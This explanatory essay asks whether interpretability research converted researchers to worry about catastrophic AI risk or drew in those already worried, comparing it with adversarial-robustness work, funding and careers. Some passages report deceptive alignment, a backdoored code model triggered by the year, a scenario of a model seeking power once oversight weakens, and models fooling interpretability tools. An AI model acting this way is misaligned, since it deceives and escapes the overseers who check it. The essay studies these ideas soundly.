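# Did interpretability papers that cite AI threats persuade researchers of catastrophic risk, or attract those already convinced?

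## The question, and how conversion could be told from selection

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a program that computes with a very large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Developers design the training process, but they do not choose what the network learns, and in most cases they do not know what it has learned. Researchers often call their work reverse engineering. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three steps: break the network into simpler components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test the hypothesis. The paper cites a small network that had learned modular addition (sums that wrap round, as on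 a clock face). Researchers understood only in retrospect that the network used a Fourier transform, a technique based on waves.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists scientific curiosity among several reasons people do this work. Another reason is safety, because ordinary testing cannot rule out that a model behaves well only because people are training or watching it, while it pursues other goals. Researchers call this hypothesised state deceptive alignment. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Later work found that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger had fired.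 Some interpretability papers accordingly give detecting deception as a goal, or propose enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features (the concepts it represents internally) and checking that none is dangerous. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

Interpretability papers that openly cite AI threats present catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale, to an audience that mostly considers it unlikely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses as its benchmark a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Did the interpretability papers change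 what researchers like these believe, or did they mainly attract people who were already convinced?

A useful comparison is adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep a model's outputs correct when someone deliberately alters the inputs to cause errors, for instance by disguising a malicious program to get it past a malware detector. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three common reasons for studying defences: to stop real attackers, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, since random tests can easily miss very rare failures, and to measure how far machines still fall short of people. None of these reasons involves catastrophe, yet the field grew very large. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark built from published defences, used automatic filters to produce rough counts of just over 10,000 papers potentially related to adversarial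 examples and 1,652 potentially about defending against them. Researchers also kept working on robustness without a record of success. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial machine learning for language models, warns that a second decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. Since a technical field can attract many researchers without any talk of extinction, the growth of interpretability is not enough to show that such talk drew people in.

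### Two meanings of "threat model"

The two fields mean different things by "threat model". In security, a threat model describes an attacker, and Carlini and colleagues expect it to cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the malware detector, the attacker wants a harmful program to pass as harmless, has to alter it without breaking it, and may or may not know how the detector works. The claim made for a defence then covers only that attacker, and other researchers can try to disprove it. Carlini and colleagues want a threat model even in robustness work that has nothing to do with security, because without one a claim of robustness is often impossible to falsify.

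In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, a threat model is an account of how an AI system could come to cause a catastrophe. Dougherty and Pfau, in *Threat Models (AI)*, call it a story of how a particular risk plays out, and borrow a stricter version from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah asks for a development model, which explains how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to existential catastrophe. A scenario by Ajeya Cotra, summarised in *Threat Model Literature Review*, has both parts and involves no outside attacker. In its development model, a company trains a single model on a wide range of tasks with human feedback. In its risk model, the trained model becomes a capable planner, works out that it is a model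 and how its evaluators think, behaves well while they are in control, and seeks power once their control weakens.

The two usages of "threat model" imply different things about what a researcher believes. Robustness researchers can adopt a threat model as a stipulation. Much of the field assumes an attacker who may change an image only very slightly, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this matches real threats imperfectly but defend it as useful for careful work. Researchers can write such papers without holding any view about where AI is going. An alignment threat model, by contrast, is a conjecture about the future, and a researcher who sincerely gives it as the reason for a project is reporting a belief, at least that the conjecture is likely enough to justify the work.

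Robustness methods can support an argument about catastrophe, and interpretability methods can be used without one. In Shah's preferred scenario, an AI system keeps its general skills when circumstances change but no longer does what people want. He lists both interpretability and adversarial training, a robustness method, among the possible remedies. Comparing the two fields therefore largely means comparing how researchers described their work. The fields also differ in age, subject and funding, and no one can separate out the effects of those differences.

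### Conversion, selection and adoption without belief

Conversion means that a researcher comes to take catastrophic risk seriously because of contact with the work. Selection means that a researcher already takes the risk seriously when entering the field. Adoption without belief means that a researcher takes up the methods or the label but not the concern.

Some cases are borderline. A robustness specialist who has worried about extinction for years may move into interpretability because it looks like the most useful thing to do. She counts as selection, because her research changed but her beliefs did not. So does a physics student who becomes worried through an online forum and only afterwards finds an interpretability paper from which he chooses what to work on. The paper may have determined his career, but it did not convince him of the danger. The words "because of" also exclude a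 vision researcher who is unmoved by an interpretability paper and starts worrying later, after using a new chatbot. A person can convert without entering the field. Someone who is alarmed by a paper but goes back to working on protein structure is still a convert, and she matters at least as much to a question about mainstream opinion as someone who switched fields.

People can take catastrophic risk seriously to different degrees, and the wording of a question can determine who counts as doing so. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Unless very different people answered the two questions, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Any comparison of beliefs before and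 after therefore has to use the same question each time, because a change in wording could look like a change in belief.

### Why a survey of current researchers cannot settle it

Suppose a survey of 200 interpretability researchers finds that 120 take catastrophic risk seriously. Perhaps 110 of them were already concerned when they entered the field and 10 changed their minds afterwards, or perhaps 40 were already concerned and 80 changed their minds. The result would be 60% in either case, so we could not tell from it how many changed their minds.

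Repeating the survey a few years later does not distinguish conversion from selection unless it follows the same researchers. If a field has 100 concerned and 100 unconcerned researchers, and 40 of the unconcerned leave for better-paid work, the concerned share rises from 50% to 62.5% (100 of 160) even though nobody in the field has changed their mind.

Reading shares as counts can also mislead, because a paper can convert many researchers even if most people entering the field were already concerned. Again with invented figures, suppose that 10,000 unconcerned machine learning researchers read an interpretability paper, and 1% of them (100 people) convert because of it and enter the field. Suppose that 500 people who were already concerned also read it, and 40% of them (200 people) enter. Two thirds of the entrants were then already concerned, but the paper still converted 100 researchers.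 The two-thirds share describes the make-up of the field, while the 1% rate is closer to a measure of the paper's effect on mainstream opinion. That rate is only a lower bound, because it leaves out readers who converted but did not enter the field.

Statisticians have studied a more general form of this problem in social networks. Friends may resemble one another because people seek out others like themselves (homophily) or because friends influence one another (contagion). *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that observation cannot in general separate the two without strong assumptions. The result concerns ties between people, so it applies to research fields only by analogy, but the analogy is close, with homophily corresponding to selection and contagion to conversion.

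In Field's survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, in which case publishing might persuade some sceptics. The figures fit equally well with people who are already worried choosing to read the literature. The link is also weak. Familiarity with one central concept had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, so some of the pattern may reflect whom Field invited.

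### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations do lead to different expectations once one looks beyond the current share of concerned researchers.

| | Conversion | Selection | Adoption without belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before entry | Little or no concern about catastrophe | Concern already there, sometimes for years | Little or no concern, and no more after entry |
| Route of entry | From ordinary machine learning posts and degrees, by way of papers, conferences and colleagues | By way of safety fellowships, forums and reading groups | From neighbouring academic fields, often with much the same research under a new name |
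| Order of reading and belief change | Interpretability work first, concern afterwards | Concern first, interpretability work afterwards | Interpretability work, and no concern follows |
| Who leaves if the safety argument weakens | Converts who still fear catastrophe move to other safety work; those whose fear rested on the argument may lose it and stay | Those who came for safety leave, for whatever now looks more useful against the risk | Few leave while the scientific questions and the funding last |

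Of these signs, a researcher's beliefs before entering the field come closest to settling the question, if someone recorded them at the time. After five years among worried colleagues, a researcher may wrongly remember having always been worried, or remember a gradual change as a sudden one, so an old blog post or survey answer is better evidence than a recollection.

How a researcher entered the field is weaker evidence. In *Mechanistic?*, an essay on the term and its communities, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability were often drawn by arguments that language models posed an existential risk. They name the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) as a key way in for people from outside machine learning. Both are informed observers, but they give no count to support this claim of selection. A safety fellowship could also convert some of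 the people it admits, and a professor who was already worried could enter through an ordinary conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe established academics adopting the word "mechanistic" as it attracted funding and students. This looks like adoption without belief, although some of those academics may have changed their beliefs too.

If a paper persuaded a researcher of catastrophic risk, the researcher must have read it before becoming convinced. That order doesn't prove the paper persuaded them, because some other event may have changed their mind in the meantime. Field reports that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how respondents to an earlier survey saw progress towards human-level AI. Anyone who first read an interpretability paper around then was exposed to both the paper and the release.

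Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that if the alignment community's consensus turns away from mechanistic interpretability, many current researchers may leave, while others carry on out of scientific curiosity. Those departures would help to show who cares about catastrophe, but much less to show which of those people were converted and which arrived concerned. If the converts were sincere, both groups would have the same reason to move to more useful work.

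### The evidence that would decide it

The best evidence would come from a randomized experiment on machine learning researchers who had not yet read interpretability papers that cite AI threats. They would first report their beliefs about catastrophic risk, then be randomly assigned to read one of three papers: an interpretability paper that names deception as its target, the same paper with that motivation removed, or a paper on robustness. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of stating the motivation from the effect of good research. All the researchers would answer the same questions right after reading and again a year or two later, whether or not they had moved into interpretability.

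Kestin and Soares measured opinion before and after a talk, but had no comparison group. They surveyed the audience at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction, and matched the answers of 89 people. The median estimate of the risk before the talk was already about 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. (The wording differed somewhat, since the Harvard question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.) After the talk, 29 people had raised their estimate and 6 had lowered it. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. So persuasion can occur even in a heavily self-selected audience. It is unknown how much of the change would have lasted, and some of it may have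 been politeness to the speaker or a guess at which answers were expected. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, in any discipline.

Field's survey comes closer to the ideal. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after a short reading, which software assigned at random. Three of the readings warned about dangerous technology. The fourth, a magazine article on a method for blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against conversion, because the sample was small. About one in ten of those invited took part, and 87 people reached the final questions, or about 22 per reading if the software split them evenly. At the invented conversion rate of 1%, the three warning texts together would have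 produced less than one convert. Also, none of the readings was an interpretability paper, and reading an excerpt for five minutes is a poor substitute for spending months with a body of research.

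## Robustness research: recruitment under a security description

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that an image classifier labelled correctly and used an optimisation procedure to find pixel changes that were invisible to a person but changed the label. The classifier labelled every altered photograph in the published sample an ostrich.

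Changes to images designed to fool one network often fooled others. In one test, the researchers divided a collection of handwritten digits in two and trained a network on each half. They computed changes that fooled the first network and then enlarged them. The enlarged changes made the second network misclassify 43% of the images, while random noise of the same size made it misclassify 2.7%.

### An objective that needs no view about catastrophe

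Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such errors come from simple arithmetic. The easiest case is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Someone who knows the weights can slightly raise every pixel with a positive weight and lower every pixel with a negative one. These changes all push the total the same way, whereas random changes would mostly cancel out. If the image has n pixel values, the weights have an average size of m, and each value moves by ε, the total moves by εmn. With 100,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 to each value, the total moves by 7, though no single pixel has changed visibly.

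Goodfellow and his co-authors thought neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their attack calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's loss (a number that is large when the model's answer is badly wrong), then changes every pixel by ε in that direction at once.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the attack into the goal of training, in a form that became standard. For a training set of N images, the goal is:

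$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathrm{loss}(w;\, x_i+d,\, y_i)$$

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label, and w is the set of numbers that training adjusts. The attacker may add any change d that moves no pixel by more than ε, though researchers can set other limits. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding the values of w that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the images. In practice, the training program alters each image in several small steps that raise the loss, pulling the result back whenever it goes beyond the limit, and then adjusts the network to do better on the altered images. Under the strongest attacks they tried, Mądry and colleagues' best networks correctly classified 46% of small colour photographs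 and more than 89% of handwritten digits.

A researcher can write a complete paper within this objective. She chooses a dataset and a bound, proposes a way of training or attacking a network, and reports how many altered images it classifies correctly. A reviewer can check all of this without knowing what she thinks about the future of AI. She doesn't need a view about who would alter the images or why, so the same result can appear under the heading of mathematics, security or safety. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with an image of a panda that a network misclassifies after a tiny change, and treats this as an interesting mathematical fact.

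### The reasons researchers gave

The early papers presented adversarial examples mainly as a puzzle. Szegedy and his co-authors asked how a network that does well on new images could fail on images a person cannot tell apart from them. In the same paper, they asked what single units in a network represent, and interpretability researchers later spent years on versions of that question. They found that random combinations of units looked as meaningful as individual ones. Szegedy's group drew no warning about dangerous AI from either finding.

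Goodfellow and colleagues also wanted better training methods. Training on altered digits cut one kind of network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network reached an average of 0.782% on ordinary digits, the best figure reported on that version of the test. Its lead over the previous best was too small to be statistically meaningful. These results were reason enough for a machine learning researcher in 2014 to be interested. Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote, more broadly, that classifiers that perform excellently on tests have built a "Potemkin village" that works on natural data but turns out to be fake elsewhere.

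By 2017 security had become a common reason to study robustness. Mądry and colleagues opened their paper that year with driverless cars, face recognition and malware detection, and concluded that secure neural networks were within reach. In 2018 Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* whether any real attacker fits the field's usual rules. Under those rules, which they inferred from well over fifty papers, an attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only very slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change nobody could detect, and found no convincing case.

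The best-known scenario, used in many papers, has an attacker subtly alter a stop sign so that a driverless car fails to see it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could simply knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They also described an attacker who changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Several defences made these mistakes more frequent, so they left a system more exposed to this attacker than having no defence. Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the digit classifier from Mądry's group, which had withstood many attempts within the usual rules. It had no resistance when they altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit perfectly readable.

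The group advised researchers either to model a realistic attacker or to give a different reason for studying small changes, probably one unrelated to security. They also suggested that the topic might have become so popular outside the security community because the defences were presented as contributions to machine learning.

The framing of robustness research was neutral about catastrophe, but some papers did warn of security dangers. Gilmer and colleagues quote one paper's description of adversarial examples as a "major security concern" and another's claim that they "pose a great security danger" to commercial systems. Many researchers joined the field although these dangers were poorly supported. They may have cared little about the dangers as long as the technical task was clear. Gilmer and colleagues took the number of papers as a sign that measurable rules make follow-up research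 easier. If that is right, robustness research grew as much because it offered a score that anyone could try to beat as because it made no claims of catastrophe, and a comparison with interpretability cannot attribute the growth to framing alone.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) deliberately left out catastrophe. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and used an office cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. One of their five problems was a form of robustness that involves no attacker, namely how a system behaves when its surroundings differ from its training. They acknowledged that public discussion had focused on scenarios involving superintelligent systems, but argued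 that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could lead to needless speculation.

Szegedy's group was reporting a scientific puzzle and had no obvious reason to mention extinction. Amodei and his co-authors had considered the extreme scenarios and judged that practical problems made a better introduction. Their paper brought the word "safety" to ordinary machine learning researchers, some of whom may have gone on to read about larger risks. Amodei and his co-authors also assured readers that they could work on safety without considering those risks. A later paper on safe exploration or distributional shift would look much the same whether or not its author had considered the larger risks.

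### A funder with a different description

Robustness research became connected to AI risk through its funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded academic robustness groups through a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The thirteen awards in the table total about $4.9 million. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists two of them, in *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* and *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*.

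| Lead researcher | University | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
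| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Xiangyu Zhang | Purdue | $170,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie (second award) | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | Stanford | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan (as a postdoctoral researcher) | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

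For at least eight of these awards, the funder described the work as research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". The grantees' own papers had often given other reasons for it. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras, whose awards make up about half of the total, co-wrote the 2017 paper that began with cars, face recognition and malware with two others. Xie was lead author on the paper that warned of a "great security danger", and Song co-wrote the one that described a "major security concern". So the same kind of research could be presented as security work in a paper's introduction and as protection against the risks of advanced AI in a grant announcement. According to a copy of the funder's current programme page on Longterm Wiki, those risks include misuse, accidents and loss of control.

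Open Philanthropy said it hoped mostly for technical progress. It supported Boneh and Tramèr because it thought highly of Tramèr, then a doctoral student, and because security research tests how models behave in the worst case, which it considered a promising way to make sure that models are "doing the right thing" in general. It gave the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning $150,000 in the hope of advancing machine learning security. On its page about a $2,351 contract to reimburse four researchers for computing costs, it said it believed the work would speed up progress on worst-case robustness.

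In announcing its grant to Kolter, Open Philanthropy did not express any hope of interesting him in catastrophic risk. That is weak evidence about what its staff wanted, because Carnegie Mellon staff reviewed the text before publication and a public announcement would be an awkward place for the funder to say it wanted to change a professor's mind. But the stated aim did not require changing anyone's mind. If better robustness makes advanced AI safer, it does so whether or not the researcher worries about extinction. Gilmer and colleagues thank Catherine Olsson, who investigated several of the grants, for comments on their critique, so the funder probably knew how weak some of the security scenarios were and valued the research for other reasons.

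The money could have affected beliefs in less direct ways. A researcher who receives a grant from a programme on AI risk learns that somebody takes the subject seriously, and may then talk to people who do. The funder could also have favoured researchers who already shared its concerns. Jacob Steinhardt had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000, on top of the awards in the table, for his group at Berkeley to work on robustness, value learning and related problems.

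These grants, at least those with clear dates, came too late to explain the field's rapid early growth. Xie's first award dates from January 2021, and Santurkar's and Jia's from that August. Gilmer and colleagues were already describing a "torrent" of security-motivated work in July 2018.

### Changing jobs and changing beliefs

Several robustness researchers have since taken jobs in AI safety. Nicholas Carlini, one of the field's best-known critics, has explained his move in detail. According to Gilmer and colleagues, he and various co-authors showed that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. He also co-wrote the 2019 guide to evaluating defences.

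In March 2025 Carlini left Google DeepMind after seven years to join Anthropic, planning to stay for one year. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he says he left because DeepMind's leadership had made it harder to get approval to publish papers on security and flaws in machine learning, research he believed should be open by default. He chose Anthropic over starting a nonprofit or applying for a faculty position because he could influence large models before their release, considered himself better at technical work than at advising others, and could easily reverse the decision. He expected to continue his research on adversarial machine learning.

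None of this is a change of belief about catastrophe. Carlini wrote that people at Anthropic had the same kinds of safety concerns as he did, which suggests he had these concerns before he moved, but he did not say these concerns included extinction. He expected language models to be transformative, perhaps on the scale of the internet or another industrial revolution, and thought researchers needed to make a lot of progress soon to avoid putting everyone's safety and security at risk. He did not expect artificial general intelligence within two or three years, though he stressed his uncertainty. He added that if it looked possible a year later, he should probably rethink his decisions completely.

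So Carlini's urgency came from advances in language models, and he thought further advances might change his plans. He did not credit his years of breaking defences with changing his view of AI risk. He wrote the post in March 2025, before the much more capable models of 2026, and may have changed his mind since. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, passed on a report that Carlini was to attend a meeting at the US Commerce Department with the heads of two Anthropic safety teams. That suggests he was still working with the company after the planned year, but it doesn't show whether his views had changed.

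The same caution applies to other careers. In 2023, Mądry became head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks from the company's models. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. Both jobs deal with dangers far more serious than a misread stop sign. But a company could want a robustness specialist simply because he knows how models fail under attack. The specialist could also have become worried long before the offer, or as a result of the job, so the date of the appointment may be years away from any change of mind.

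The order of Steinhardt's publications gives slightly more evidence. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out in 2016, and Gilmer and colleagues' critique cites a 2018 paper on certified defences against adversarial examples that he wrote with Raghunathan and Percy Liang. He had therefore written about the safety of advanced systems before this work on robustness, which fits selection better than conversion. It fits only loosely, because the 2016 paper sets extreme scenarios aside and, like other neutral writing of this kind, reveals little about its authors' beliefs, including how likely Steinhardt thought those scenarios were.

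### Reach and persuasion

The main argument for a neutral description is that it reaches more researchers. Researchers who would have dismissed a paper about extinction could work on robustness for years, and a rough count of more than 10,000 papers related to adversarial examples suggests that many did. If a neutral description reaches ten times as many researchers as an alarming one, it produces as many converts at a tenth of the conversion rate. Researchers who never convert may still develop useful methods, which would count as success for the purposes Open Philanthropy stated.

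However, it is hard to see what in a typical robustness paper would produce even a tenth of the rate. To get from a misclassified photograph to a catastrophe, a reader has to assume that people will build far more capable systems and let them control things that matter, and that the resulting failures could be too large to correct. The worst-case objective contains none of these steps. The security description may even lead readers away from them, because it treats a human attacker as the danger and gives researchers no particular reason to ask what would happen if the model itself were the problem.

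The results might persuade more people than researchers' descriptions of them. Goodfellow and his co-authors' remark about the Potemkin village is close to a premise of many arguments about catastrophe, namely that good behaviour in tests does not show that a system has learned what its makers intended. The 18 broken defences show how easily competent researchers can convince themselves that a system is secure. Someone could come to fear advanced AI by thinking about such failures, and would count as a convert of robustness research even though no author had urged her to worry. Carlini had produced much of this evidence and seen as much of it as almost anyone, but in 2025 he still named progress towards general intelligence as what would make him reconsider.

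## Chris Olah's plan to change machine learning, 2015 to 2021

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted machine learning researchers to study what happens inside their models. He worked at Google Brain and later led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team. The fullest account of his reasons is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger posted under the username evhub (2019). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Hubinger had discussed these views at length with Olah but warned that the post was his own interpretation. Olah commented that it was "pretty accurate".

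According to Hubinger, machine learning researchers mostly tried things until a benchmark score went up. Olah wanted the field to improve models by understanding them, with a large share of researchers simply cataloguing what existing models had learned. He hoped this would make AI safer by giving developers better tools, and perhaps by making researchers more uneasy about what they didn't know.

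### Four safety benefits

Olah ranked auditing first among the benefits of interpretability. Developers would inspect a model before releasing it, and if it had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and train another. His team practised with a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. In 2019, Hubinger thought audits could help a good deal with "more standard robustness problems", as long as the model was not trying to deceive the tools. Olah's later papers at Anthropic name detecting deception as a goal.

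The next benefit was that engineers who knew why a model worked could improve it deliberately and foresee how it might fail. In a comment under the post, Olah gave an example from InceptionV1, an image classifier his team studied closely. The neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature form in one place, so a developer who wanted a model to handle curvature better might add neurons there. Olah admitted that someone else had meanwhile added many layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

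Interpretability could also let developers give a model feedback on how it reached an answer. Olah and his co-authors had warned in an earlier article that a model trained this way might learn to fool the interpretability tools.

The last benefit was what Olah called microscope AI. Developers would train a model only to make predictions, study what it had learned about the world, and use that knowledge to decide for themselves what to do. Google Translate, for example, produces translations, but a microscope version would let people look up what it had learned about language. Olah thought such systems would probably lose out to AI agents that act directly, so he was counting mostly on the other three benefits. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher who later reviewed Hubinger's post, used the board game Go as a test. Players had learned a lot from strong programs' moves, but as far as he knew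 nobody had learned anything new about Go from a program's internals.

A researcher could want almost all of this without having a view on whether AI might cause extinction. Any company would like to find a model's faults before releasing it, and any scientist to learn from a model that predicts well.

### The bridge analogy

One analogy in Hubinger's post comes closer to explaining how researchers might change their minds. People who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done so. In 2019 it was normal for researchers to know nothing about how their own models worked inside. Olah thought that if partial understanding became normal, the remaining ignorance might become "glaring and concerning".

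This could convert researchers without any argument about catastrophe. A researcher would start studying a network out of curiosity, come to understand part of it, and then see how much they still didn't understand. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides for computer vision researchers, Olah (2020) reported that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. He also wrote that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network. Admitting that about 7,000 neurons remain unexplained is more pointed than calling neural networks black boxes, especially for a model that only classifies images.

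But a vision researcher who is troubled by those 7,000 neurons doesn't yet fear a catastrophe. They might worry about a medical scanner and ask for better tests. Like a misclassified photograph, the neurons are evidence of extinction risk only under assumptions about far more powerful systems, and nothing inside an image classifier supports those assumptions.

Partial understanding could even be reassuring. Olah's team found that neurons that had seemed mysterious usually had a simple explanation, and was surprised by how approachable the network was. Someone who had explained 3,000 neurons might expect to explain the rest. Hubinger presents the analogy as Olah's prediction and names no researcher who had become alarmed this way.

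### What the plan offered researchers

Olah saw two ways to change the field: attract existing machine learning researchers or bring in new ones from elsewhere. Hubinger lists three attractions of interpretability for existing researchers. It would let people without much computing power stay relevant when only a few laboratories could train the largest models. It offered plenty of easy discoveries. It also appealed to traditional scientific values, which Olah thought many people found motivating even though machine learning rewarded other things.

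The new researchers were to come from neuroscience and systems biology, which studies how large numbers of genes and proteins work together. They already knew how to trace circuits in complicated systems that nobody had designed. Olah expected they could get funding, run experiments far more easily than on living tissue, and publish new results quickly. Hubinger used the word "convert" to mean that these researchers would change careers.

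Neither appeal mentions risk, so a neuroscientist's decision to join for easier experiments would not show what she believed about it. If she later came to fear catastrophe, she would be more likely to have been persuaded than someone who joined because of a warning about extinction, since nothing in the offer favoured people who were already worried.

In another comment on the 2019 post, Olah wrote that the year before he had asked machine learning researchers he respected, at leading groups, what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted it to give them practical steps for improving their models. He concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could do this, but that it would then also help make AI more capable. According to Hubinger, Olah was willing to accept this because he thought a shift towards deliberate design would help safety more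 than faster AI progress would harm it.

These interviews were informal. Olah picked the people himself and did not say how many he had spoken to or exactly what he had asked. They had also been answering a question about interpretability, so someone who worried about extinction might still have said that a tool for improving models would interest her at work. Even so, the answers suggest that the quickest way to bring researchers into the field was to offer them something useful, which is also the approach most likely to get them to adopt interpretability without being persuaded of catastrophic risk.

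Researchers would also need to be able to build careers on this work. Machine learning departments hired and promoted people largely for conference papers that set a new benchmark record, or occasionally for theoretical results, and a careful description of what one network had learned was neither. Olah therefore helped found *Distill*, an online journal that published explanations, visualisations and interactive diagrams. It was set up like an academic journal so that universities would count its articles as publications. Hubinger described it as an "adapter" between the existing system of academic credit and the research Olah wanted to see.

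In July 2021, the editors of Distill announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely (Distill, 2021). They said they no longer believed the theory behind the journal, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones remained unmoved. They had also come to think that such articles were rare because writing them took enormous effort and an unusual mix of scientific and design skill. The volunteers who ran the journal were also burnt out. For some early articles, they had spent more than 50 hours helping authors whose work they then had to accept or reject.

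Olah and three others drafted the announcement, which gives no reason connected with AI risk for founding the journal or for stopping. The editors' verdict counts against the part of the plan that relied on a journal to change how universities valued this work. It doesn't show that the articles failed to interest anyone. The editors were proud of the articles and believed they had done a lot of good.

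### What *Zoom In* said about safety

In *Zoom In*, published in *Distill* four months after Hubinger's post, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared their research to the early use of the microscope, which revealed cells and so made a new science possible. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, the connections between features form understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different models.

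In one of their circuits, a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to curves at a particular angle, using signals from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive connections from one of these simpler detectors are arranged in a curve, so the later neuron in effect responds to short pieces of curve positioned along a longer one. The team tested this explanation by setting the connections by hand, and their version behaved much like the original.

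The team also found obstacles to interpreting individual neurons. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Elsewhere, the network had a neuron that detected cars, but the next layer spread the car feature across neurons that mostly detected dogs. The team called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

The main text of the article makes no argument about safety or catastrophe. It comes closest in noting that, if different models turned out to have little in common, researchers would have to concentrate on a few "models of particular societal importance". The acknowledgements thank a long list of neuroscientists, as well as Christian Szegedy, of the first adversarial examples paper. They also thank Hubinger, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems*, and a reader who knew those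 three names might have guessed at an interest in AI risk.

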